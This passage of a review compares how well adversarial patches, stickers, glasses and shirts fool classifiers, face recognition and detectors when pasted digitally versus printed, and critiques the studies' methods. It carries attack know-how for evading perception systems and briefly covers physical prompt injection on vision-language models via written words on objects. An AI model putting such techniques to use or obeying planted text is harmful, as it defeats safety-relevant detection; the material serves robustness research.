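|---|---|---|
| File colours | 80% | 60% |
| Printed colours | 70% | 40% |

The drop attributed to each change can depend on the order in which the changes are made. An experimenter who changes the colours first finds a drop of 10 points from colour and another 30 from blur, while one who starts with blur finds a drop of 20 points from each. Both sets of measurements are correct, and both add up to 40 points.

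This happens because success depends on a threshold. Suppose a patch lowers a car's score to 0.20 and the detection threshold is 0.50. Dull colours and blur each raise the score by 0.20. Either change on its own leaves the score at 0.40, so the car stays undetected. Together they raise it to 0.60 and the car is detected, so if the changes are added one at a time, whichever comes second appears to cause the whole failure.

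Averaging over both orders gives 15 points for colour and 25 for blur. This divides the total fairly but requires testing every combination of causes, which takes 4 tests for two causes and 16 for four. Some combinations are also hard to make physically, since a paper patch has to be printed before it can be attached to a car. Experimenters can report the order of their tests along with the losses, and avoid describing a cause's share as the amount that fixing that cause alone would recover.

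It also helps to measure scores as well as successes. In the threshold example, the score rises by 0.20 at each step, so the experimenter can see the first loss even though the success rate has not changed.

### Screens, cardboard figures and other substitutes

Reprinting patches and posing people takes time, and small differences in placement can affect the results more than the choice of patch. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (the study that builds patches from areas of uniform colour) used a digital screen instead of prints and life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities instead of people, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The team filmed each patch from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. They recorded the detector's highest score in each frame, then averaged these scores for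 each patch.

The screen can change patches without anyone touching the scene, so the figure's pose and clothes, the light, and the patch's size, position and angle all stay the same. This makes it a good way to compare the strength of two patches. The team also tested a black screen and a patch of random noise. Even under these conditions, the scores jumped unpredictably at some distances, and the team suggested losses in the imaging process and the surrounding light as possible causes.

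The set-up leaves out most of what printing does to a patch. A screen emits light, so its colours do not depend on inks or paper, and it stays bright when the room is dark. It cannot fold or crease like a shirt. It can also add effects that a print would not, such as false stripes where its pixel grid interferes with the camera's. Cardboard figures are flat, so they narrow more than a person does when seen from the side. A success on this set-up shows that the pattern still works when filmed by a camera and seen from a different viewpoint, but the patch could still fail in print.

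A screen is therefore most useful as an extra test in a matched comparison. An experimenter could paste a patch into the image digitally, show it on a screen and print it on paper, keeping it in the same place each time. The difference in results between the pasted patch and the screen comes mainly from the camera and the screen, while the difference between the screen and the paper comes from inks, paper and reflected light. This comparison introduces the causes in a different order from the tests with printed pictures, so it also provides a check on how much each cause contributes.

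The study's results do not show the size of the gap between digital and physical performance, because its pasted tests measured average precision on a standard collection of photographs, while its screen tests measured the highest score on cardboard figures. The team also tried two patches on real people, but warned that they could not directly compare the scores because each person's pose was only approximately the same.

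Tests with miniatures still use a printed patch, but they replace the real scene with a scale model. Shrestha and colleagues point out that the scaling they used for their die-cast vehicles does not account for surface finish, material or the movement of a real aircraft.

Yuan and Zhang replaced both with a computer reconstruction of a real scene. Besides the overlay, they tested a version in which the patch was part of the reconstructed object's surface. This version succeeded in 46.0% of views, almost the same as the 45.3% for printed patches, and like them it failed from close up and far to the side. From more than three metres away and nearly straight ahead, however, it succeeded in 42.2% of views, compared with 24.7% for the printed patch. Yuan and Zhang needed the printed photographs to find this gap, and because of it they limit their main conclusions to shorter distances.

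### Signs of a faulty comparison

Some problems are visible from a paper's description of its methods:

- **Different photographs.** Hartnett and colleagues made their patches using existing satellite, aircraft and drone images, then filmed the prints in the Californian desert. They chose this deliberately, as a realistic test of an attack under unfamiliar conditions, but a comparison between the two settings cannot isolate the effect of printing.
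- **Different patch sizes or files.** A larger patch usually has an advantage whether or not it is printed, so a paper should give the size in pixels as it appears in both sets of pictures.
- **Different thresholds or rules for success.** A lower threshold in the printed test lets the model keep weaker detections, which makes printing look more harmful than it is.
- **A control in only one test.** In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, a pasted random pattern on a car's roof lowered objectness by 29% on average, but the printed results include no random pattern. Some of the printed patch's effect may come from covering the roof.
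- **Patches chosen after the printed trial.** The winner of a printed trial probably had some luck.

Different metrics are harder to spot because their names can sound alike. The aerial study used an "objectness reduction rate" for pasted patches and an "objectness score ratio" for printed ones. The first is the average of each car's percentage drop in score. The second is the average score with the patch divided by the average score without it. Suppose two cars score 0.9 and 0.3 without a patch, and the patch leaves the first car's score unchanged but reduces the second's to zero. The average drop is 50%, but the ratio of the averages is 0.45/0.60, or 75%, which corresponds to a drop of 25%.

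Choosing a patch after seeing the printed results can make the loss from printing look much smaller than it is. Suppose ten patches all have a true printed success rate of 40%, and an experimenter tests each in 90 different scenes. By chance, the best of them will score about 48% on average. If the experimenter then compares only this patch with its pasted version, the loss will look about eight points too small. The experimenter can avoid this by photographing the chosen patch again in new scenes.

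Leaving out disappointing results has a similar effect. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports how well its pasted patches worked on detectors not used to optimise them. The team also ran physical tests on such detectors, but the paper says the results "were not good enough to be reported". Even poor results would have shown how much of the pasted patches' success on unfamiliar detectors carried over to the physical tests.

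## Measured differences for image classifiers and face recognition

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether pictures altered to fool a classifier would still fool it after being printed and photographed with a phone. The study changed every pixel slightly instead of adding a patch, so its percentages do not apply to patches. But it introduced the print-and-photograph test, which later studies have copied.

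### Whole pictures on paper

The team printed original and altered versions of each picture on the same sheet, with a QR code in each corner. They used an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, indoors and from roughly straight ahead. Software found the codes, straightened the photograph, cut out each picture and gave it to Inception v3, a standard classifier. The team discarded any photograph in which the software missed a code, which usually removed 3% to 6% of the pictures.

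The study compared three attacks, each of which could change a pixel by at most a fixed number of levels out of 255. The "fast" attack changes every pixel once, by the full amount, in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The "basic iterative" attack takes many steps of one level each. The "least-likely-class" attack also takes small steps, but towards the label the classifier considered least likely for the original picture.

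To measure the loss, the team defined a **destruction rate**, the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after printing and photographing:

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X_k)\,\big(1-C(X'_k)\big)\,C\big(T(X'_k)\big)}{\sum_k C(X_k)\,\big(1-C(X'_k)\big)}$$

$X_k$ is an original picture, $X'_k$ its altered version, and $T$ the process of printing, photographing and cropping. $C$ is 1 if the classifier gives the right label and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the pictures that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, and the numerator counts those it got right again in the photograph. If an attack fools the classifier on 50 pictures and the classifier labels 20 of them correctly in the photographs, the rate is 40%.

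Each experiment used 102 pictures. Some sets were random. For others, the team preselected pictures that the classifier confidently got right in the original and confidently got wrong in the altered file. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly when pixels could change by up to 16 levels:

| Pictures | Attack | Original file | Altered file | Photo of original | Photo of altered | Destruction rate |
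|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fast | 85.3 | 36.3 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| Random | Basic iterative | 81.4 | 28.4 | 72.9 | 49.0 | 40.4 |
| Random | Least-likely-class | 79.4 | 1.0 | 71.1 | 60.0 | 72.2 |
| Preselected | Fast | 100.0 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Preselected | Basic iterative | 100.0 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Preselected | Least-likely-class | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

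Printing reversed the order of the attacks on the random pictures. The least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest of the three in the files but the weakest in the photographs, so a tester who chose an attack for printing by its digital score would have picked the worst one. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks rely on subtler changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily.

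The destruction rate doesn't account for the harm that printing does to the original pictures. For preselected pictures under the least-likely-class attack, with a limit of 2 levels, the rate was 93.1%, so the classifier still got 6.9% of the altered pictures wrong after they were printed and photographed. It also got 7.8% of the photographed originals wrong, so there is no sign that the attack still had an effect. Comparing each altered picture with its original avoids this problem. On random pictures with a limit of 16 levels, the fast attack lowered accuracy by 49.0 percentage points in the files and 43.4 in the photographs, so it retained 89% of its effect. The basic iterative attack retained 45% and the least-likely-class attack 14%.

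Preselection lets the attacker check which altered files work before printing any. It lowered the fast attack's destruction rate but raised the rate for both iterative attacks. The team infers that the iterative attacks reach high confidence through finely adjusted combinations of pixels that are lost when the print is photographed. Preselection also sets the digital success rate at 100% by definition, so a test that uses it cannot show that an attack works better in print.

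The team applied one change at a time to 1,000 altered files to find out which part of the process undid the attacks. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, in some cases 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks. Blur should weaken a patch less, because a patch can use larger shapes and much stronger contrast than a change of 16 levels.

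### Optimising through the printer and camera

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on ResNet-50, another standard classifier, using six pictures, a colour laser printer and an iPhone 13 Pro. They tried both ordinary digital attacks and attacks that took the printer and camera into account at every step.

The team printed the current version of these pictures, photographed the sheet and measured the classifier's error on the photograph. Adjusting the file to change that error requires calculating how each pixel affects it, which nobody can do exactly for a real printer and camera. The team instead used an approximation called a straight-through estimator, which treats the difference between the photograph and the file as fixed. Brightening a pixel in the file is therefore assumed to brighten the same pixel in the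 photograph by the same amount. The optimiser used this approximation to adjust the file, and the team printed it again, continuing for twelve steps.

The table shows how many of the six pictures the classifier got right under the iterative attack. Without an attack, it got five right in the files and five right in the photographs.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary attack, file | Ordinary attack, photo | Attack through printer, file | Attack through printer, photo |
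|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 levels | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 levels | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 levels | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Printing removed roughly half of the ordinary attack's effect. The attack optimised through the printer worked better in print than as a digital file at every limit. With a limit of 2 levels, its file was no more harmful than the original images, so the attack would have looked useless in a purely digital test, but its print made the classifier misclassify three of the five pictures it had been getting right.

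This probably happened because the optimiser was adjusting the file together with the distortions that printing adds. Without those distortions, the pattern is incomplete. The same could happen to a patch that an attacker has tuned to a particular printer, so a low score for a pasted patch does not prove that the printed version is harmless.

The samples are so small that one picture can change a success rate by 20 percentage points. Xu and colleagues took only one photograph of each sheet and used the same printer and phone for optimisation and testing, so the attack might be weaker with another printer. They also tried the method on patches, but only in a driving simulator.

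Studies of ballot scanners have used much larger samples. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested classifiers that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble, attacking 500 empty bubbles before and after printing. Two neural networks, VGG-16 and Twins, were highly vulnerable to the digital attacks but not especially vulnerable to the printed ones. A support vector machine, which is a simpler classifier, was vulnerable to both. For two of the models, allowing larger pixel changes did not always make the printed attack stronger.

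*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) covers 1,000 printed examples for each type of attack and again finds that the attacks that work best as digital files differ from those that work best in print. It also measures how faithfully each print reproduced the digital changes. The attacks that printed most faithfully were not the most successful, so a good colour match is weak evidence that an attack still works after printing. The scanners in these systems read flat paper, so the results don't cover the changes in angle and distance that affect an object in a street.

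### Spectacle frames, stickers and the first patch

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues tested printed patterns on eyeglass frames. The wearer of such frames can try to avoid being recognized as themselves, which is called **dodging**, or to be recognized as a particular other person, which is called **impersonation**. Impersonation is usually harder because only one wrong identification counts as success.

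When the team altered a whole face in software, they could fool a network by changing each pixel by an average of only 1.7 levels, but printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. So they used glasses frames, which cover only about 6% of the picture but which the attacker can give any colours. They optimised the frames with penalties for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and for unprintable colours, printed them on glossy photo paper and stuck them to real glasses.

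Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, and took 30 to 50 photographs for each attack. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, with those from earlier tests in which software added frames to existing photographs.

| Network | Goal | Pasted frames | Printed frames, each wearer | Printed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
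| Recognises 10 people | Dodging | 100 | 100, 97, 80* | 92 |
| Recognises 10 people | Impersonation | 100 | 88, 88, 16* | 64 |
| Recognises 143 people | Dodging | 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100 |
| Recognises 143 people | Impersonation | 100 | 100, 16, 100 | 72 |

\* Larger frames, covering 10% of the picture.

Dodging still worked well when the frames were printed, but the success of impersonation depended on who was imitating whom. With printed frames of the usual size, one researcher did not dodge the smaller network in any photograph, although pasted frames had worked for all ten people it could recognise. The asterisked 80% in the table comes from larger frames made afterwards.

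The gap is hard to interpret because Sharif and colleagues optimised the pasted frames for individual photographs, while the printed frames had to work across a set of them. They also didn't test plain printed frames as a control. The missing control matters most for dodging, because when the team digitally added randomly coloured frames to pictures, some immediately fooled Face++, a commercial service.

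Brown and colleagues measured success rates for the first adversarial patch only when it was pasted digitally, so there is no matching figure for printed copies. They suggest that the patch was weaker on a phone app because they had not optimised it for printing. But they had not optimised it for the app's model either, and either omission could explain the result. They also advised readers who print the patch to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

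Road signs have the opposite gap, with detailed results for printed attacks but none for pasted ones. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) tested altered signs photographed from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees to the side. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier chose the attacker's label and had recognised the unaltered sign from the same position. Black and white stickers made one classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. On a second classifier, a different set of stickers succeeded from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of frames.

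Stickers shaped like graffiti succeeded in only 10 of the 15 positions. Four of the five failures happened at 5 feet, the closest distance, and none at 15 feet or more, so loss of detail with distance did not cause them.

Cropping made a large difference to these results. Both classifiers need a picture of the sign alone, so the researchers cropped each photograph by hand to match the pictures they had used for optimisation. When they instead cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the first classifier and from 80% to 60% on the second. The stickers were the same, so the whole loss came from cropping, which is done in software after the photograph is taken. A comparison of pasted and printed patches should use the same cropping method for both.

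### Printed patches on faces since 2022

*Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) states that physical attacks in this field have usually been less successful than digital ones. The results in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) seem at first to contradict this.

That method chooses both the pattern and its place on the face, away from the eyes and mouth. The team tested it digitally on four open-source networks and a commercial service, each of which had to pick the right person from a database of 5,752. For three of the networks and the commercial service, they also printed patches on photo paper, filmed people wearing them and counted the share of video frames in which the attack succeeded. In five of the eight comparisons, the printed rate was higher than the pasted one:

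| System | Goal | Pasted, all test faces | Printed, facing the camera | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | Dodging | 96.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| ArcFace34 | Dodging | 72.9% | 75.3% | 54.9% |
| CosFace50 | Dodging | 62.5% | 62.0% | 38.7% |
| Commercial service | Dodging | 52.2% | 33.2% | 17.3% |
| FaceNet | Impersonation | 72.8% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| ArcFace34 | Impersonation | 50.3% | 65.1% | 32.7% |
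| CosFace50 | Impersonation | 40.1% | 46.7% | 18.7% |
| Commercial service | Impersonation | 37.6% | 25.2% | 9.5% |

But the team printed only patches that had already succeeded digitally. Their pasted success rate was therefore 100%, and the printed column shows how much of that success remained after printing. Multiplying the pasted and printed columns gives a rough estimate of how often the attack would work in print on a face nobody had preselected. This assumes that patches which fail when pasted also fail in print, and that the people in the videos were typical of the test faces. By this estimate, printing reduced success in every case except dodging FaceNet, and cut the rates for the commercial service by two-thirds or more.

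The printed rates also apply only to people facing the camera and moving slightly. When they turned their heads 45 degrees to the side, the success rate for dodging FaceNet fell from 100% to 36%. A change of lighting hardly affected dodging but cut the success rate for impersonation from 83% to 41%. According to the paper, under changed conditions the network often still misidentified the person, but not as the intended target.

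*RSTAM* (2022) provides better evidence that a printed attack on face recognition can match its digital version. It tested adversarial face masks, printed on a compact photo printer, against five commercial systems. At one camera position, the confidence scores were not much lower than in the digital test, even though the prints were visibly distorted, and for two versions of the attack on Face++ they were higher. The scores measure confidence in the false match, so they do not show whether more attempts would have succeeded.

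Simulation can also preserve the ranking of two attacks without predicting their success rates. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of adversarial glasses, first on computer models of 200 faces with adjustable pose and lighting, then on five volunteers wearing physical glasses. Their own design beat the older one, GenAP, in both tests. Against the CosFace network, the volunteers' glasses succeeded in 65% to 72% of cases with the new design and 42% to 58% with the old, depending on whether the head tilted, the head turned or the light changed.

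It is unclear whether the real glasses did better or worse than the simulated ones, because the account of the volunteer test omits which network the team used to optimise them. If the team used CosFace itself, the simulated rates for the new design on one set of faces were 87% to 99%, and the real glasses did worse. If it used another network, ArcFace, the simulated rates were only 32% to 47%, and the real glasses did better.

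### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Recent classifiers often use vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and compare them with one another. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches designed for older detection networks also fooled transformer classifiers, but it left printed tests and comparisons with random noise to future work.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have also had little testing with printed patches. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes earlier attacks on them as almost exclusively digital, and its own attack uses light instead of a printed pattern. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) tests patches on models such as LLaVA-1.5, but mainly in digital tests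 that do not fully account for sensor noise, lighting or camera angle.

More physical evidence exists for attacks that use readable words. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put written instructions on objects in the camera's view. They tested ten models in simulated and real settings and reported success rates of up to 98%.

The closest thing to a matched comparison comes from Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*. Nine people photographed objects next to sticky notes on which they had handwritten a misleading word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. For each of the 1,162 photographs, the team made a second version by covering the writing with the note's own colour, and a third by typing the same word onto the blank note. The three versions share the same scene, camera and light, and the blank note serves as a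 size-matched control. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
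| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that words typed onto an image digitally closely reproduce the effect of words handwritten on real notes. This is less true of the two CLIP models, which match pictures to labels. The typed word fooled them in 43% of pictures on average, and the handwritten word in 31%. For the other four models, which answer in words, the averages were much closer, at 26% and 28%, and in several cases the handwritten word had a larger effect than the typed one.

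These results are weak evidence about adversarial patches, because a printer and camera preserve large letters much more easily than a finely optimised pattern. The typed and handwritten words also differ in lettering as well as in how they were added to the picture. For the models that answer in words, the averages for the two versions are close, but in about one picture in five only one version fooled the model. The typed word failed in 38% of the pictures in which the handwritten one worked.

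## Measured differences for object detectors at ground level

In Eykholt and colleagues' tests, stickers on stop signs made two classifiers misread the signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the published photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The team gave no detection rates because they thought the result too clear to need a statistical test.

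Their explanation is that the classifiers received tightly cropped pictures of the sign, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance, since near and far signs end up the same size. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern sits in a slightly different place in each box. This fits the drop in success that Eykholt and colleagues found when they cropped at random. However, nobody had optimised those stickers for a detector, so digitally pasted copies might have failed too. The result shows that an attack that works on a classifier may fail on a detector, but it does not measure how much printing weakens an attack.

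### Stop signs made to fool detectors

A few months earlier, the same group had tested printed attacks designed for YOLO. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), they cropped stop signs from 100 photographs and altered the whole of each sign in three ways. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from two distances. The table shows the percentage of signs that YOLO detected:

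| Printed picture | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sign | 65 | 28 |
| Fast attack | 57 | 29 |
| Iterative attack | 29 | 27 |
| L-BFGS attack | 34 | 33 |

From 1.5 metres, none of the attacks made the signs harder to detect, and the paper concludes that attacks of this kind are little threat to a moving car. But YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, which left few for an attack to hide. From half a metre, the iterative attack hid many signs, with a destruction rate of 32%, compared with 86% at 1.5 metres.

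The team also attached large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely missed the altered signs, though it labelled one of them a sports ball in two frames.

Later that year, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, produced signs that did work in print. They filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and marked the corners of each sign by hand. Software used the corners to warp one pattern onto the sign in every frame, matched the pattern's brightness to the scene, and adjusted it to lower Faster R-CNN's average score. These patterns covered the whole sign. When the team confined them to a small area, like a patch, the pasted versions sometimes hid distant signs but failed at medium and close range.

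The researchers printed three patterns, stuck them to a real sign 30 inches wide and filmed it while driving past. For comparison, they counted how often the detector, Faster R-CNN, missed an ordinary stop sign nearby. The table gives the percentage of frames in which it missed the sign. The last two columns cover only frames with trees behind the sign, and are calculated by adding up the paper's separate counts for each distance.

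| Pattern | Pasted | Printed | Ordinary sign | Printed, trees behind | Ordinary sign, trees behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 35 | 42 | 28 | 1 |
| 2 | 91 | 57 | 52 | 57* | 8 |
| 3, the most extreme | 98 | 63 | 26 | 83 | 8 |

\* Only the brighter of two printed versions, because the darker one has no ordinary sign to compare it with.

Over all frames, the detector missed the ordinary sign more often than the one with pattern 1, but this comparison is misleading because the ordinary sign was only 20 inches wide and had less than half the area of the altered one. In the pattern 1 drives, the detector missed the ordinary sign in 73% of frames with sky behind it. With trees behind it, the detector almost always found the ordinary sign. In those frames, the three patterns raised the share of missed signs by about 27, 49 and 75 percentage points.

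Distance mattered much more for the printed patterns than for the pasted ones, which worked at almost every distance. With trees behind the sign, printed pattern 1 hid it in 22 of 34 distant frames but in only 1 of 47 closer ones. Pattern 3 hid it in all 34 distant frames and in 10 of the 18 closest. A car approaching either sign would therefore have had some chance to detect it before passing. Frames from one drive are very similar, so these counts amount to only a handful of independent trials.

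### Posters that hide people

Unlike stop signs, which all look alike, people differ in build, clothing and posture. Thys and colleagues still showed that a single patch could hide many different people from a detector when pasted digitally into images. For the printed version, they presented pictures and a video of people holding a sheet about 40 cm square. They judged that it worked quite well but gave no success rate.

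Cheng et al. and Wei, Wang et al. later measured printed copies of this patch. The success rate varied widely with distance and camera, so a single figure would mean little.

Wu and colleagues made a larger comparison, in which they pasted many patches onto photographs of people and then printed some of them as posters. The table shows the average precision for people in the pasted test, in per cent, where lower means a stronger attack:

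| Patch | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| Random noise | 52.0 | 59.8 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Detail from a painting by Seurat | 43.4 | 51.6 |
| Optimised on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 21.5 |

The painting has colours and figures similar to those in the patch optimised on YOLOv2, but it lowered Faster R-CNN's precision no more than plain grey did. In a supplement, Wu and colleagues also pasted in photographs of a cat and a dog, which lowered Faster R-CNN's precision to 49.9% and 48.2%, about the same as grey. The patch that Brown and colleagues designed to fool classifiers lowered precision slightly less than grey, to 54.0%. A person-hiding patch therefore needs a pattern optimised for detectors.

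The printed test used 630 photographs, taken with ten different posters and with no poster. The optimised posters outperformed the controls, which were a white sheet, the painting and the YOLOv2 patch held upside down. All the optimised patches lost some effect in print, but the rates are published only in charts, so the loss cannot be calculated exactly.

The patches that did best when pasted also tended to do best in print, but the pasted results poorly predicted how well a particular detector would resist printed patches. The YOLOv2 patch removed about three-quarters of Faster R-CNN's average precision when pasted onto photographs, yet this version of Faster R-CNN was the most robust detector against posters, with only a slight loss. FCOS, which predicts how close each point is to the centre of an object, was the most vulnerable. Wu and colleagues suggest that this was because the posters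 covered the middle of the person, but they note that the control posters did too without fooling it.

The effect of the training photographs also varied by detector. A poster optimised on INRIA, the pedestrian dataset that Thys and colleagues used, did surprisingly well against YOLOv2, but it worked less well on other detectors than a poster optimised on the more varied COCO dataset.

### What the paper dolls can show

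Wu and colleagues inferred from their paper dolls that the imaging process caused most of the loss in effectiveness when patches were printed. That inference depends on comparing the dolls with the pasted patches, but the published figures are not directly comparable. The pasted results are average precisions on a large collection of photographs, while the doll results are success rates on 20 photographs, using only YOLOv2. A patch can lower average precision a great deal and still leave most people detected, so part of the apparent loss may come from the change of measure.

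Pasting the same patches onto the same 20 photographs and measuring their success rate would give the missing figure. The comparison would still need a baseline for the dolls without patches, because a reprinted person may be easier to hide than the one in the original photograph.

The inference is plausible, given Kurakin and colleagues' results with blur, noise and compression, but the tests with dolls don't measure how much of the loss the camera caused.

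### Patterns on shirts

Shirts crease and stretch, so they are a harder test than posters. Wu and colleagues photographed one person in eight shirts at ten locations, from the front and back and from two distances. This gave 320 photographs, and they took 40 more without an adversarial shirt. Shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs but did not work well on other detectors. FCOS, which was very vulnerable to posters, was hard to fool with shirts, possibly because shirts look more like the clothes in its training pictures.

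Each shirt appears in only 40 photographs. If a shirt succeeded in 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 35% to 65%, even if the photographs were independent. Smaller patterns were less effective than larger ones. Repeating the pattern to cover the whole shirt did not make it less effective, although the team had not designed it for that.

Thys and colleagues had predicted that a good simulation of clothing would make it possible to print a working adversarial T-shirt. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues simulated clothing by measuring how real shirts move. They filmed people walking in a shirt printed with a chessboard pattern, and software tracked the corners of the squares to calculate how the cloth shifted and creased between frames. During optimisation, the software bent the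 adversarial pattern in the same way. They also printed 960 colour samples on a T-shirt and fitted a formula to predict how each colour in the file would look on the cloth.

The pasted test used ten more chessboard videos, with the finished pattern inserted digitally. The printed test used a real shirt made with the pattern and 24 new videos of its wearer walking with one or two other people. A frame counted as a success if the detector missed the wearer but found someone in ordinary clothes. The table gives success rates in per cent for three patterns: the full method, the same method without the simulated creases, and a pattern made with the code of Thys and colleagues at the same size and on the same training videos.

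| Detector | Pattern | Pasted | Printed | Gap in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Full method | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| YOLOv2 | Without creases | 48 | 37 | 11 | 77% |
| YOLOv2 | Code of Thys and colleagues | 24 | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| Faster R-CNN | Full method | 61 | 47 | 14 | 77% |
| Faster R-CNN | Without creases | 34 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| Faster R-CNN | Code of Thys and colleagues | 22 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

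Five of the six patterns kept about three-quarters of their pasted success rate when printed, whether strong or weak. The weakest pattern on YOLOv2 would seem the most resistant to printing if judged only by the gap between its pasted and printed success rates.

These losses are smaller than in most other studies of detectors. One likely reason is that the pasted test was more realistic, since its pattern followed the movement of a real shirt, whereas most pasted tests put a flat rectangle on the person. The high retention may therefore show both that the shirt was robust and that the pasted test predicted the printed result well.

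Simulating creases greatly improved Xu and colleagues' patch but made Wu and colleagues' patch worse. Xu and colleagues copied the deformations of actual shirts, while Wu and colleagues generated random ones, which may have been harder to optimise for or less like real cloth. The studies also used different training pictures and methods, so the type of deformation may not explain the different results.

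Xu and colleagues write that success fell by around 10% in all the printed tests. Their own figures show a wider range:

| Printed test of the full method | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 64 | 50 |
| Outdoors | 47 | 42 |
| New places and people | 59 | 48 |

Against YOLOv2, the pasted pattern succeeded 74% of the time. The printed pattern's success rate was 10 points lower indoors and 27 points lower outdoors. The two tests used different videos, and three of the four places in the videos used for pasting were indoors. Some of the outdoor drop may therefore be due to the surroundings, which might have weakened a pasted pattern too.

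The team did not test a shirt with an unoptimised print. Requiring the detector to find a second person excludes frames in which it missed everyone, but does not show whether a bold print alone would hide its wearer. The shirt made with Thys and colleagues' code is the closest to such a control. If an ordinary print matched its 18% success rate, the full method's printed shirt would have a net success of 39 percentage points on YOLOv2. The team also used a detection threshold of 0.7, higher than Thys and colleagues' 0.4, which makes it easier for a person to count as hidden.

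In further tests on YOLOv2, the shirt worked well up to 4 metres away and at angles of up to 20 degrees. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of sight, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. Success also varied with posture, from 63% of frames when the wearer ran on the spot to 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat. Cluttered surroundings were less of a problem, with success rates of 73% in a busy office, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crossroads.

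### False detections in APRICOT

APRICOT, the collection by Braunegg and colleagues, tests patches that make a detector report an object that is not there. The team made 60 patches, one circular and one square for each combination of ten objects and three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet), and printed them 10 inches wide on matte card. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches with their phones, indoors and outdoors, at distances and angles they chose themselves.

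For the pasted test, software inserted each patch into 15 COCO photographs. The table shows how often, in per cent, a detector put a box with the intended label on the patch, and how often it put a box with any label there:

| Patch made for | Tested on | Intended label, pasted | Intended label, printed | Any label, pasted | Any label, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
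| SSD | SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |
| SSD | Faster R-CNN | 8 | 14 | 71 | 39 |

On the detectors they were made for, printed patches produced the intended label 8% to 34% as often as pasted ones. This large drop may not be due to printing alone, because the printed patches were also smaller. They typically filled about 2% of the picture, while the pasted patches filled 5% to 25%. Even the smallest pasted patch was about 1.6 times as wide, relative to the picture, as a typical printed one.

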